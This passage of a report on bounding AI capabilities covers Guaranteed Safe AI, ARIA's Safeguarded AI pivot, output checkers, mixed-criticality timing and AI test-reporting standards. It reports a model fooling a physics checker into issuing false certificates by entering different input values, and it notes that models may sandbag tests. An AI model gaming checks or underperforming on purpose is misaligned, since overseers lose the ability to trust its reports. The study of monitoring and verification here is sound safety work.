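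The limit weakens much further if the model can write down intermediate results. It can then record the order of the cups after the first instruction, read that back, apply the second instruction and continue. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so the number of consecutive computation steps grows with the length of the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much this adds, for an idealised transformer with an input of length $n$:

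| Intermediate steps allowed | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more |
| About $n$ | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time covers most of what people use computers for, so the last row rules out very little that would worry the regulator. These results also concern what some choice of weights could achieve. They don't show that training will find those weights, so they can't replace testing a particular model.

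### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI to obtain strong guarantees for AI systems despite these obstacles. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

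One of their examples is using a language model to translate software from one programming language to another, and the same approach would suit the hospital's repairs:

1. The world model states what inputs the pharmacy software can receive and what an attacker can do.
2. The specification requires the repaired program to do everything the old one was meant to do, without certain kinds of security flaw.
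3. The language model writes a repair and, if it can, a proof that the repair meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks the proof, and the hospital rejects the repair if the check fails.

The hospital doesn't need to understand the language model, because a correct proof holds no matter who or what wrote the repair. This avoids the problem of the network's size, but the hospital still has to specify what it wants and describe the environment the software runs in.

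Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7. At level 1, the world model is a simulator that is learned from data and that nobody can interpret. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4 it comes with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in any situation. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of the people around it.

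They also want protection in case the world model is wrong. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverged. In a self-driving car, the backup would have to bring the car to a safe stop, since switching off the controller at speed would be dangerous. The developer could also limit the guarantee to a short period and require a new proof before the system continued.

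### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the appropriate amount. Second, an AI system could only carry out a complicated dangerous plan if the world were predictable enough to plan in, and in that case an adequate world model should be possible too. Third, every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit.

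The last reply is right, but explicit assumptions can still be false. The argument about planning is weaker, because an AI system could make accurate predictions even if no one could turn its knowledge into a model that people can audit.

The proposal also needs specifications for concepts as vague as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety need them too, and that AI will help write them. They add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car must not hit anyone" is fairly clear. This works for cars because the harm is a physical event involving the car, but a model's help with designing a weapon might lead to harm years later, through the actions of someone unknown to the developer.

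AI progress could make the most difference to the objection that proofs take too much work. Proofs about even simple software have needed a lot of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training AI systems to write the proofs, and limiting those systems to mathematics and computer science so that they learn little about the outside world. Much of the work would be needed only once, because developers could reuse the specifications and verification methods for later systems. Ammann agrees that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with system size, and treats how much AI can help as an open question.

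### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

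In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had stopped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also expected to reject every applicant.

Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. The new plan moves the £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write and check proofs. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before, and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications, such as energy networks. It explained on its *Safeguarded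 AI* page that AI progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

By late 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack each verified system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call, which closed in July. The programme is due to end in 2027.

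ARIA has moved from putting guarantees on powerful AI towards using AI to prove things about other software. It changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not because a proof had failed, so the move isn't evidence that guarantees for AI are impossible. Still, one of the best-funded attempts to build a gatekeeper has ended without testing the idea at full scale. The new work could help the hospital, since software without exploitable flaws is safer no matter how capable the attacker's model is.

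### Estimating from the weights without a proof

An evaluator who can't prove a bound might still learn something from the network's weights that sampling would miss. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is developing estimates that use the weights in this way.

If the input to a single ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an evaluator can calculate its average output without running it. The average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. An evaluator who instead estimated it by running the ReLU on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

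*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. (An MLP is a simple network in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer.) In a wide network, each unit adds up many values from the previous layer, so its input is close to normally distributed. The method starts with the distribution of the network's inputs and calculates the means and correlations of each layer's values from those of the previous layer. Versions that use more compute also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

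A proof has to assume the worst about everything it doesn't track, while this method treats most of it as zero. The estimate is much closer to the truth when the ignored correlations are negligible. When they aren't, it can be too high or too low, with no warning.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. They also proved that for any fixed depth, the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers only certain kinds of unit, which do not include ReLU.

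The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs would need. That many runs would almost always miss an event with a probability of around one in 570,000, but the method estimated the probabilities of such events with a typical error below 30%. If this worked on the hospital's model, evaluators could estimate the rate of a failure they had never seen.

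That is still a long way off. The theorem bounds the average error over randomly chosen weights, not the error for any particular network. Training also gives the weights structure that the method doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that an estimate for a trained network would need information about how training produced it. An adversary who chose the weights could hide a rare behaviour in the correlations that the method ignores. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts that people type.

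They nevertheless conjecture that reasoning about a network's weights can always do at least as well as sampling, given enough information about where the weights came from. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. Results on random networks give the conjecture some support, but no one has tested it on anything like a language model.

### Certifying a design instead of the model

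Another way to ask for less is to check each output instead of proving anything about the model, as in the hospital example. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) describes such a system for five kinds of problem, including electrical filters, drone rotors and DNA strands. The language model proposes a design, and ordinary software calculates whether it satisfies the relevant equations. If the design fails, the software reports what went wrong and the model tries again. The system ends with one of three verdicts: certified, impossible or unknown.

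Vyas and Stoev tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 solvable design problems. It produced valid designs for 26 on its own and certified designs for 44 with the checker.

They also found that a badly designed checker is easy to fool. In one test, the model had to verify that two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 suns had a "chirp mass", a quantity used to study gravitational waves, of 50 suns. The correct value is 28.1, so the request was impossible. But the checker let the model enter the masses itself, so the model could enter a different pair, such as two bodies of about 57.4 suns each, and receive a certificate for a correct calculation about the wrong system. On problems of this kind, the model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 attempts.

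The researchers solved this by locking the fixed values from the problem and having the software calculate the result. They then saw no false certificates in 80 attempts with two models. If those attempts were independent random trials, they would show only that the false-certificate rate is below about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The checker's design is stronger evidence, because the model cannot change the locked values or supply the result.

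A certificate depends on the software being correct, locking the right values, and using equations that describe the real world well enough. Vyas and Stoev give the example of a drug mixture that satisfies the standard theory of how particles clump together but fails in the laboratory because of forces the theory leaves out.

The system gives the verdict "impossible" when several different designs have failed for the same physical reason. This verdict is weaker than "certified" because those failures don't prove that every design would fail. In one case the model labelled a solvable problem "impossible". Inferring that a model lacks an ability because it failed some tests is the same mistake.

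### Certifying the software around a language model

Unlike physical designs, most of what a language model writes has no equations to check it against. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a preprint from the company Ascendr, Koomullil (2026) proposes certifying the calculations that other software performs on a model's output. Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, verifies each certificate.

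In one of Koomullil's examples, a system that recommends drugs splits a recommendation into separate claims and reports that 95% of the evidence supports the recommendation. But one claim, that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug, contradicts the drug's official label. Koomullil's software adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and provably blocks the recommendation if the total exceeds a set limit.

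The proof covers the addition and the comparison with the limit. It doesn't cover the judgement that the label contradicts the claim, which another AI model makes. In all, the certificates depend on five kinds of assumption that remain unproved:

- Rewordings that the software treats as equivalent really do mean the same thing.
- The software has split the answer into the right claims.
- It has judged correctly whether the sources support or contradict each claim.
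- The confidence it assigns to each step of the model's reasoning is correct.
- The samples it uses are independent and come from the same distribution.

The certificate lists the assumptions it depends on, so a hospital can decide whether to accept them. If a source document is wrong and the model consistently repeats the error, the checks won't catch it.

In a test of the contradiction check, the software caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the rest. The test used the fifth version of its plan, after earlier versions had led to changes in the hypotheses, so it needs to be repeated independently.

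Another test involved an AI agent that could change files. Before each action, the software checked a list of conditions. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil introduced, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden commands. It blocked no harmless actions. The proofs were valid, but the other third of the unsafe actions got through because the specified conditions didn't cover them.

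These certificates can help the hospital, which controls how its staff use the model and can require every output to go through the checker. They don't give the regulator an upper bound on what the model can do, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the checker.

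## Two-tier reporting in other safety-critical engineering, and how far it fits AI

Engineers who work on aircraft, satellite navigation and nuclear power often use two figures for the same quantity. A measured figure describes normal performance, and a more cautious one supports safety decisions. The closest precedent for AI is software timing, where engineers also have to set limits for programs they can't test on every input.

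### The longest run observed and the longest run possible

A program that fires a car's airbag has to finish before a deadline, so its engineers want to know its worst-case execution time, which is the longest it could take on its processor with any permitted input.

Engineers can rarely measure a program's worst-case execution time directly, because there are too many combinations of inputs and starting conditions to try. The longest run in a set of tests gives only a lower bound, and an upper bound requires analysing the program. The true value lies between them, just as a classifier's worst-case accuracy lies between the accuracy measured under attack and the accuracy guaranteed by proof. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that the literature often fails to distinguish the worst case from estimates of it.

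Stattelmann, Oriol and Gamer (2014), in *Execution Time Analysis for Industrial Control Applications*, illustrate the analysis with a loop that checks every second entry in a list of 100 and stops if it finds the number 70. With some invented times added, the steps are:

1. Find every route through the program. The loop can repeat at most 50 times.
2. Use a model of the processor to work out the longest time each piece of code can take. Suppose each repetition takes at most 10 ticks of the processor's clock, and everything else takes at most 20.
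3. Find the longest route. If 70 appears only in the last entry checked, or not at all, the program can take 50 × 10 + 20 = 520 ticks.

If 70 always came among the first eight entries checked in testing, the tests would never record more than 100 ticks.

Because of Turing's result, no method can calculate such a bound for every program. Engineers avoid this problem by writing time-critical programs in a restricted style, with a fixed limit on how often each loop can repeat. They often have to supply these limits by hand. Becker, Metta and colleagues point out in *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time* (2018) that a wrong limit can make the result unsafe. If an engineer entered 40 repetitions for this loop instead of 50, the analysis would give 420 ticks, which would look reasonable.

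The bound may also be loose, because the analysis can include routes that the program never takes. But Stattelmann and colleagues report errors of less than 10% on simple processors when the predicted route roughly matches the measured one.

### Two time limits for one task

In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) conjectures that engineers will choose a larger upper bound on a program's running time when they need more confidence in it. Aviation standards, for example, grade software by the harm its errors could do, from level A, where an error might destroy the aircraft, to level D, where it might only be inconvenient. For level D software, engineers might use the longest time seen in normal operation. For more critical software, they might design tests to provoke long runs, and for the most critical, they might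 analyse the code.

Suppose a control task and a display task share a processor, and both run in every 10-millisecond cycle, control first. Control has never taken more than 3 ms in tests, but its certified limit is 7 ms. Display needs 5 ms. An engineer who always used control's certified limit would get a total of 12 ms and conclude that the tasks needed separate processors.

Vestal's method checks each task using figures as trustworthy as that task requires. Control is critical, so its check uses the 7 ms limit, which fits within the cycle. Display is less critical, so its check uses control's measured 3 ms, giving a total of 8 ms, which also fits.

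In general, the method finds the longest time $R_i$ that task $i$ might need to finish, including the time it spends waiting for other tasks. This is the smallest value that satisfies

$$R_i=\sum_{j}\left\lceil\frac{R_i}{T_j}\right\rceil C_j(L_i).$$

The sum covers task $i$ and every task with priority over it. Task $j$ runs once every $T_j$ milliseconds, and the brackets round up to give the number of runs. $C_j(L_i)$ is the time limit for task $j$ at the level of confidence that task $i$ requires. The same task can therefore have a longer time limit when the engineer checks a vital deadline than when the engineer checks an unimportant one.

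Having two limits can also change which task should go first. Engineers commonly give priority to the task with the shortest deadline. In Vestal's example, a critical task needs 1 ms in every 4 ms, while a less critical task runs every 2 ms and has an ordinary limit of 1 ms and a cautious limit of 2 ms. If the less critical task goes first, it could use all the processor's time at its cautious limit, so the engineer can't guarantee the critical task's deadline. If the critical task goes first, both tasks pass their checks.

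Researchers later added a rule for overruns, which *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022) traces to work by Sanjoy Baruah. In the control and display example, if control is still running after 3 ms, the scheduler (the software that decides what runs next) drops display and lets control use up to 7 ms. Control still finishes on time, but display misses that cycle. *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (Gu and Easwaran, 2020) describes a version in which the system returns to normal once the processor is idle.

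Control runs first in this example, so display couldn't have delayed it anyway. Dropping less critical tasks is more useful when they sometimes have priority, because it frees time the critical task may need.

Real systems can't always drop the less critical task. Burns and Davis explain that in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, a function's level depends on how likely it is to fail as well as how bad the consequences would be. A function might have a low level only because it rarely fails, so switching it off deliberately could still be disastrous. The standard also lets engineers build a highly critical function from several less critical components with different designs, and dropping one would undermine the safety of the whole function. *Heterogeneous MPSoCs for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Hassan, 2017) describes alternatives that reduce service to less critical tasks instead of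 stopping them.

### What the time limits were based on

Vestal tested the method on data from three aircraft systems. In the first, the time limits were on average 21.4% above the longest measured runs. In the other two they were 71.5% and 33.9% above, leaving out a few tasks with margins of more than 400%. The first system included these tasks:

| Task | Level | Longest measured run | Time limit | Margin |
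|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4, 10 times a second | A | 1.68 ms | 2.0 ms | 19% |
| P2, 20 times a second | B | 2.7 ms | 2.8 ms | 3.7% |
| PA, 20 times a second | C | 1.24 ms | 1.9 ms | 53.2% |
| P6, 20 times a second | D | 5.4 ms | 5.4 ms | 0% |

Vestal's methods let the three systems do 11%, 42% and 59% more work than traditional analysis allowed, while still guaranteeing that they would meet their deadlines. Vestal calls these results suggestive but not conclusive, because the data had been collected for other purposes and he had to guess which figure would apply at each level.

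The margins in the first system average about 17% for level A tasks and 24% for level B, so they don't rise steadily with criticality. One possible reason is that engineers had tested the level A tasks more thoroughly, so the longest measured runs were already closer to the worst case. A smaller margin can be safer if the testing behind it was more thorough.

The time limits were also less rigorous than the word "certified" suggests. Staff at several Honeywell sites told Vestal that they relied mainly on measurements, sometimes with a safety margin, and used detailed analysis only for a few critical pieces of code. Most of the limits used to certify the aircraft software were therefore upper estimates supported by argument.

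The time limits still protected the other tasks, because the system stopped any task that used up its time. This enforcement works even if nobody understands the program, but it doesn't ensure that the task will finish. If the control task needed 8 ms and had a limit of 7 ms, it wouldn't delay the other tasks, but it would fail.

### When processors became too complex

In early timing analysis, engineers could look up each instruction's duration in the processor's manual and add up the results. If one piece of code took at most 40 ticks and the next took at most 60, the two together took at most 100.

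Modern processors make this much less precise. They keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory, and they start some instructions before earlier ones have finished. Wilhelm and colleagues note that the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what the processor did before. If an analysis can't prove that the data will be in the cache, it has to allow for a slow fetch from main memory, and many such allowances can make the bound very loose.

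Even assuming the slowest outcome at every step isn't always safe. Wilhelm and colleagues describe how the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor predicts which instructions it will need next and fetches them early. If an instruction is already in the cache, the processor has time to act on a wrong prediction and fill the cache with useless instructions. Undoing this can take longer than fetching the first instruction from memory would have. A fast step can therefore make the whole program slower, so the analysis has to follow both the cache hit and the cache miss, and the number of cases grows quickly.

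Another difficulty is that processor cores on the same chip compete for memory. Hassan cites experiments in which this interference increased the worst-case time by up to 300%. An increase of that size would raise control's 7 ms limit to 28 ms, nearly three times the length of the cycle. On chips with different kinds of core, engineers also need to know which core will run a task to calculate its time limit, but the scheduler needs the time limits to assign tasks to cores.

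Baruah and Guo (2013), in *Mixed Criticality Scheduling upon Varying Speed Processors*, link part of the problem to what processors are designed for. Manufacturers design special-purpose safety processors to be predictable, which allows tight bounds. Ordinary commercial processors are cheaper to use, but their makers usually aim for high average speed.

Becker and colleagues report that researchers had come to regard sound timing analysis of modern processors as almost impossible. They propose using simpler processors, on which each instruction takes nearly constant time, and demonstrate their method on a family of 8-bit chips. Developers of AI systems have a similar choice between a powerful network that nobody can analyse and a weaker one with a useful guarantee.

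### Margins and statistical bounds

Most of industry relies on measurement, according to Wilhelm and colleagues. TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* describes the usual method as taking the longest measured run and adding a margin, such as 20%. It calls this "highly unsafe" because the tests may not include the worst input. In the loop example, where tests recorded at most 100 ticks, a 20% margin would give a limit of 120 ticks for a program that can take 520.

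Statistical methods estimate how often a run will exceed a given time limit. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 takes more than 3 ms, 1 in 10,000 takes more than 4 ms, and the chance keeps falling tenfold with each extra millisecond. Only 1 run in a billion would exceed 9 ms. Engineers could choose a shorter limit for a display than for a flight control, because a display can be allowed to fail more often.

A million test runs would show how the chance falls up to about 6 ms, but everything beyond that is extrapolation. If a rare error that never occurs during testing sends the program down a different route that takes 20 ms, the fitted curve will not account for it. In 2014 Stattelmann and colleagues wrote that there was still no generally accepted way to do this. Burns and Davis describe a more recent approach that uses hardware with deliberately random timing, which gives the statistics a firmer basis.

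Engineers now use two time limits for AI hardware too. *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for an AMD chip with a grid of small processors. Each critical task has an expected time and a longer worst-case time. If a critical task runs late, the scheduler stops giving less critical tasks to processors that critical tasks can also use.

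The guarantee has to include the time the change takes. Suppose a critical task arrives with a 10 ms deadline and might need 7 ms to run. It must start within 3 ms, so if the change could take 2 ms, the scheduler must start the change within the first millisecond. The chip can't interrupt a task, so the critical task may have to wait for a less critical one to finish. The critical task's guarantee therefore also depends on a trustworthy limit on how long the less critical task can run.

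In a test with simulated self-driving work, the scheduler reduced the processors' idle time by 65.5% and doubled the number of less critical tasks completed. But a network can meet these time limits and still give a wrong answer, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow in 4 ms when the limit is 7 ms.

### Navigation, materials and reactor cooling

Satellite navigation systems for aircraft have a 95% accuracy figure, which describes ordinary performance. For one common type of satellite-guided landing approach, the vertical error must stay within about 4 metres at least 95% of the time. To cover the other 5%, the receiver continually calculates a protection level, a distance that the true error is extremely unlikely to exceed. International aviation standards allow about a 2 in 10 million chance per approach that the error becomes dangerous without a prompt warning.

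In the American and European systems that send corrections to aircraft, the vertical protection level for this kind of approach is 5.33 times a deliberately cautious estimate of the error's standard deviation. If that estimate is 4 metres, the protection level is about 21 metres, below the approach's limit of 35 metres. If the aircraft loses some satellites and the estimate rises to 7 metres, the protection level rises to about 37 metres. The receiver then warns the pilot not to use the approach, even if the true error, which it cannot measure, is only a metre.

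For each material, aircraft makers need a strength value that nearly every part will reach. If the failure of a single part could destroy the structure's integrity, the US rule, 14 CFR 25.613, requires a value that 99% of the material will meet or exceed, with 95% confidence. If other parts could safely take over the load, the rule requires only 90%, again with 95% confidence.

Suppose engineers test 30 specimens of an alloy and find an average strength of 500 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 20. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the 90% value is about 464 and the 99% value is about 439. With 100 specimens and the same average and spread, the values would be about 469 and 446. They would be higher only because the engineers had better evidence of the alloy's strength.

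Nuclear engineers have to show that a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a pipe broke. Under the US rule, 10 CFR 50.46, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers can't cause such an accident in a working power station, so they simulate it. At first, regulators required deliberately pessimistic simulations, in which the fuel gave off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard calculation predicted. In 1988 they also allowed realistic simulations, as long as engineers accounted for uncertainty and showed that the temperature was very likely to stay below the limit.

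One common way to do this is to run the simulation 59 times, choosing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and use the highest temperature. The calculation is the same as for the binomial bound on a clean run, and it gives slightly more than 95% confidence that the highest temperature is at or above the 95th percentile of possible temperatures. With 93 simulations, engineers can use the second-highest temperature with the same confidence.

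For example, the simulation might give 1,700°F with the most likely inputs and 1,950°F as the highest of 59 runs. The higher figure covers uncertainty about the inputs but not mistakes in the simulated physics, so engineers also have to compare the simulation with experiments.

### What makes the cautious figure valid

Five conditions support the cautious figure in these fields:

| Condition | Software timing | Satellite navigation | Aircraft materials | Reactor cooling |
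|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined quantity | Execution time | Position error | Strength | Fuel-tube temperature |
| A system that engineers can analyse or model cautiously | The code and processor | The satellites' errors and positions | Specimens from a controlled process | The reactor's physics |
| Bounded conditions | A fixed program and permitted inputs | An approved type of approach | A stated alloy, treatment and temperature | A set of specified accidents |
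| Detection of trouble, with a fallback | A clock, and tasks that the scheduler can drop | A warning, and another way to land | Inspections, and parts that can share the load | Sensors, and a containment building |
| An independent authority | Aviation regulator | Aviation regulator | Aviation regulator | Nuclear regulator |

These fields don't meet every condition equally well. Nobody measures the strength of every aircraft part in flight, so manufacturers depend on controlling how suppliers make the material. A timing limit based on weak analysis can still protect other tasks if a clock enforces it. Strength on one condition can partly make up for weakness on another, but this is harder for AI systems that are weak on several.

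In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that traditional safety engineering depends on predictable behaviour, well-defined operating conditions, a complete specification and a person who can take over. They think AI systems undermine all four, although they acknowledge that parts of their argument are speculative. Their argument holds better for some kinds of AI system than for others.

### Narrow AI components

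The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks come fairly close to meeting the conditions, since their five inputs have known ranges and verifiers have proved that their advice follows certain exact rules. A separate program could check that the inputs are within range and switch to a simpler system if they aren't. Aviation already has authorities that could review the evidence, though they would still have to decide whether the rules covered the mistakes that matter.

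A network that interprets camera images is harder to bound. Rueß and Burton use the example of automatic emergency braking. Engineers can define a set of safe states, such as the combinations of speed and distance from which the car can avoid a crash, and try to prove that braking from any state in the set keeps the car within it. But the car's estimate of its state depends on its sensors and the network that interprets them. If lens flare hides a cyclist, that estimate may wrongly place the car in a safe state, and the proof then doesn't rule out a crash.

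The operating conditions are also much less well defined than a range of five numbers. Roads contain situations that no designer thought of, and the roads change after the car goes on sale. The system has to brake faster than a person could react, so the driver can't act as the fallback and engineers need an automatic one. Braking for no reason can also cause a crash.

Burns and Davis describe work that applies ideas from mixed-criticality scheduling to learned components. Each component has a guaranteed minimum value and a larger typical one. Suppose a robot needs 10 units of information before it can move safely. A fast learned component usually supplies all 10 but guarantees only 4, and a slower conventional component guarantees the other 6. The robot runs the learned component first and moves immediately if it gets all 10. If not, it also runs the conventional component.

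This plan is safe if there is always time to run both components, and it is usually fast. But somebody has to prove that the learned component never supplies fewer than 4 units, and the robot has to correctly count the units it receives. If the component supplied 4 and the robot counted 10, the robot would move too soon.

### General-purpose models

The hospital can meet several of the conditions for its own narrow purpose, because it can get a statistical bound on the repairs it needs and its staff can fix any that a checker rejects.

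Suppose the model makes 100 repairs a week, and each rejected repair takes staff an hour to fix. At the measured success rate of 87%, staff would need 13 hours a week. At the 95% lower bound of about 82%, they would need 18. The hospital could therefore plan for 13 hours and postpone routine upgrades when fixing the rejected repairs took longer, as a scheduler drops the display task when the control task overruns.

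A bad week could take more than 18 hours even if the bound on the long-run rate is correct. At a success rate of 82%, the hospital would need about 28 hours to cover 99 weeks in 100. The plan also depends on the checker, because any wrong repairs it misses will reach the pharmacy without adding to the staff's workload.

The regulator's question is much harder to fit into this structure, because it has no exact specification, nobody can analyse the whole model, and the conditions aren't bounded. An engineer who certifies a timing limit knows which program and processor it covers, but a ceiling on a model's hacking ability has to cover prompts and tools that nobody has tried.

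The biggest difference is probably in detecting an overrun. A scheduler can detect exactly when a task exceeds 3 ms, because a clock keeps time independently of the program. No equivalent instrument exists for a model's abilities, so the regulator might discover that a model has exceeded its estimated ceiling only after an attacker has used it, when dropping a less important task would no longer help.

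A developer can still enforce limits on what a model does without understanding the model, for example by capping its running time and spending or blocking network access. As with the timing limits, enforcement can make these limits hold even if the model behaves unexpectedly. But they apply only while the model runs under the developer's control, and they don't reduce what it could do for someone who stole the weights and ran it elsewhere.

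The bodies that check the evidence also have less power in AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators can demand evidence and withhold approval. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurances when it estimated a ceiling for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it needed OpenAI's approval to publish the result. Legislation could change this without any progress in mathematics.

### The case for borrowing the structure

Reporting typical and guaranteed performance as separate figures makes it harder to mistake the first for the second. An aircraft designer who saw only an alloy's average strength of 500 megapascals might forget that about half the material could be weaker. A buyer who sees only that a model passed 87% of its tests might similarly mistake that score for a guaranteed level of performance.

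Reporting two figures also lets an organisation be cautious only where it needs to be. Vestal's systems could do more work because engineers did not have to assume the most cautious time limits for all other tasks when checking the less critical ones. Vestal also suggests that engineers could save effort by establishing each limit with only as much confidence as its use requires. A hospital could use a measured success rate to schedule staff but require a statistical bound or a proof before installing repairs in the system that controls drug doses.

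A large gap between the figures can also guide further work. In the materials example, testing more specimens raised the guaranteed strength without changing the alloy. Similarly, testing a software repair model on a larger random sample can raise its guaranteed success rate without changing the model. If the gap comes from loose mathematical bounds, the developer may need a better verifier or a network that is easier to analyse.

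### The case that it lends false assurance

The most serious danger is that people will trust an AI figure because it looks like one from aviation. An aircraft's time limit is backed by an enforcement system and a regulator. If a company took the longest time horizon it had measured for a model, added 20% and called the result a guaranteed maximum, no enforcement system or regulator would back that figure.

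Measurements could easily take the place of certified bounds for AI, as they often did in software timing. Engineers needed upper limits on how long programs could run, but analysis became too difficult, so they often used measurements with a margin added. This was tolerable for protecting other tasks because the system would stop a program that exceeded its time limit, but nobody can stop a model from being more capable than its evaluators estimated.

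Timing margins are also a poor guide to the margins AI would need. They averaged between 21% and 72% in Vestal's three systems, whereas better tools and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score twentyfold in Project Naptime. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, which ordinary programs don't do in timing tests.

Supporters of two-tier reporting could reply that these are reasons to leave the guaranteed figure blank when nobody can justify one. This would work if regulators and buyers accepted blanks, but if they required a number before approving a model, companies would have a strong incentive to present an argued estimate as a guarantee.

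The structure therefore suits the hospital's repairs better than the regulator's ceiling. The hospital can detect many failures, send the work to staff and collect a new sample when its software changes. The regulator can adopt the enforced limits and the independent review, but a ceiling based on failed attacks would still not be a certified bound.

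## What a report with both kinds of bound should contain

A regulator can notice that a guaranteed figure is missing only if the report has a place for it. Existing standards for AI test reports cover much of what readers need to know about a measured figure, such as its error bars and the elicitation used to obtain it. They require less information about upper estimates.

### What existing standards ask for

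One detailed standard deals with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a higher level for full credit. Five of them matter most for bounds:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A labelled interval or a standard error | The number of test runs |
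| Elicitation | A list of the prompting methods, tools and scaffolding | Detailed descriptions, computing limits and, if possible, example prompts |
| What a score can show | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the evaluators chose them before the test |
| Falsification | What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the evaluators registered this in advance |
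| The next 3 to 6 months | How performance might improve | The reasons, and a tentative date for reaching the next important threshold |

A score that rules out a capability comes closest to an upper estimate. In STREAM's sample text, evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work.

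But the sample text compares the score with 60% without accounting for the score's uncertainty. A model that answered 54 out of 100 questions correctly would fall below 60%, although its 95% interval would run from about 44% to 64%. A safer rule would require the whole interval to lie below 60%. With 100 questions, that means a score of about 50% or less.

STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a badly designed test.

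The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says EU regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", not to the systems that people build with those models. So it would cover the developer of the hospital's model but not the hospital's repair system.

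According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match the abilities of likely attackers. The European Commission allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk, which failed attacks alone can't do.

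Signatories must also submit a safety report before releasing a model and update it as the risks change. They must judge the risks against tiers that include safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that the analysis must include forecasting and an estimate of the risk. A safety margin partly serves as an argued upper estimate, but readers can judge it only if the company explains how it chose the margin's size.

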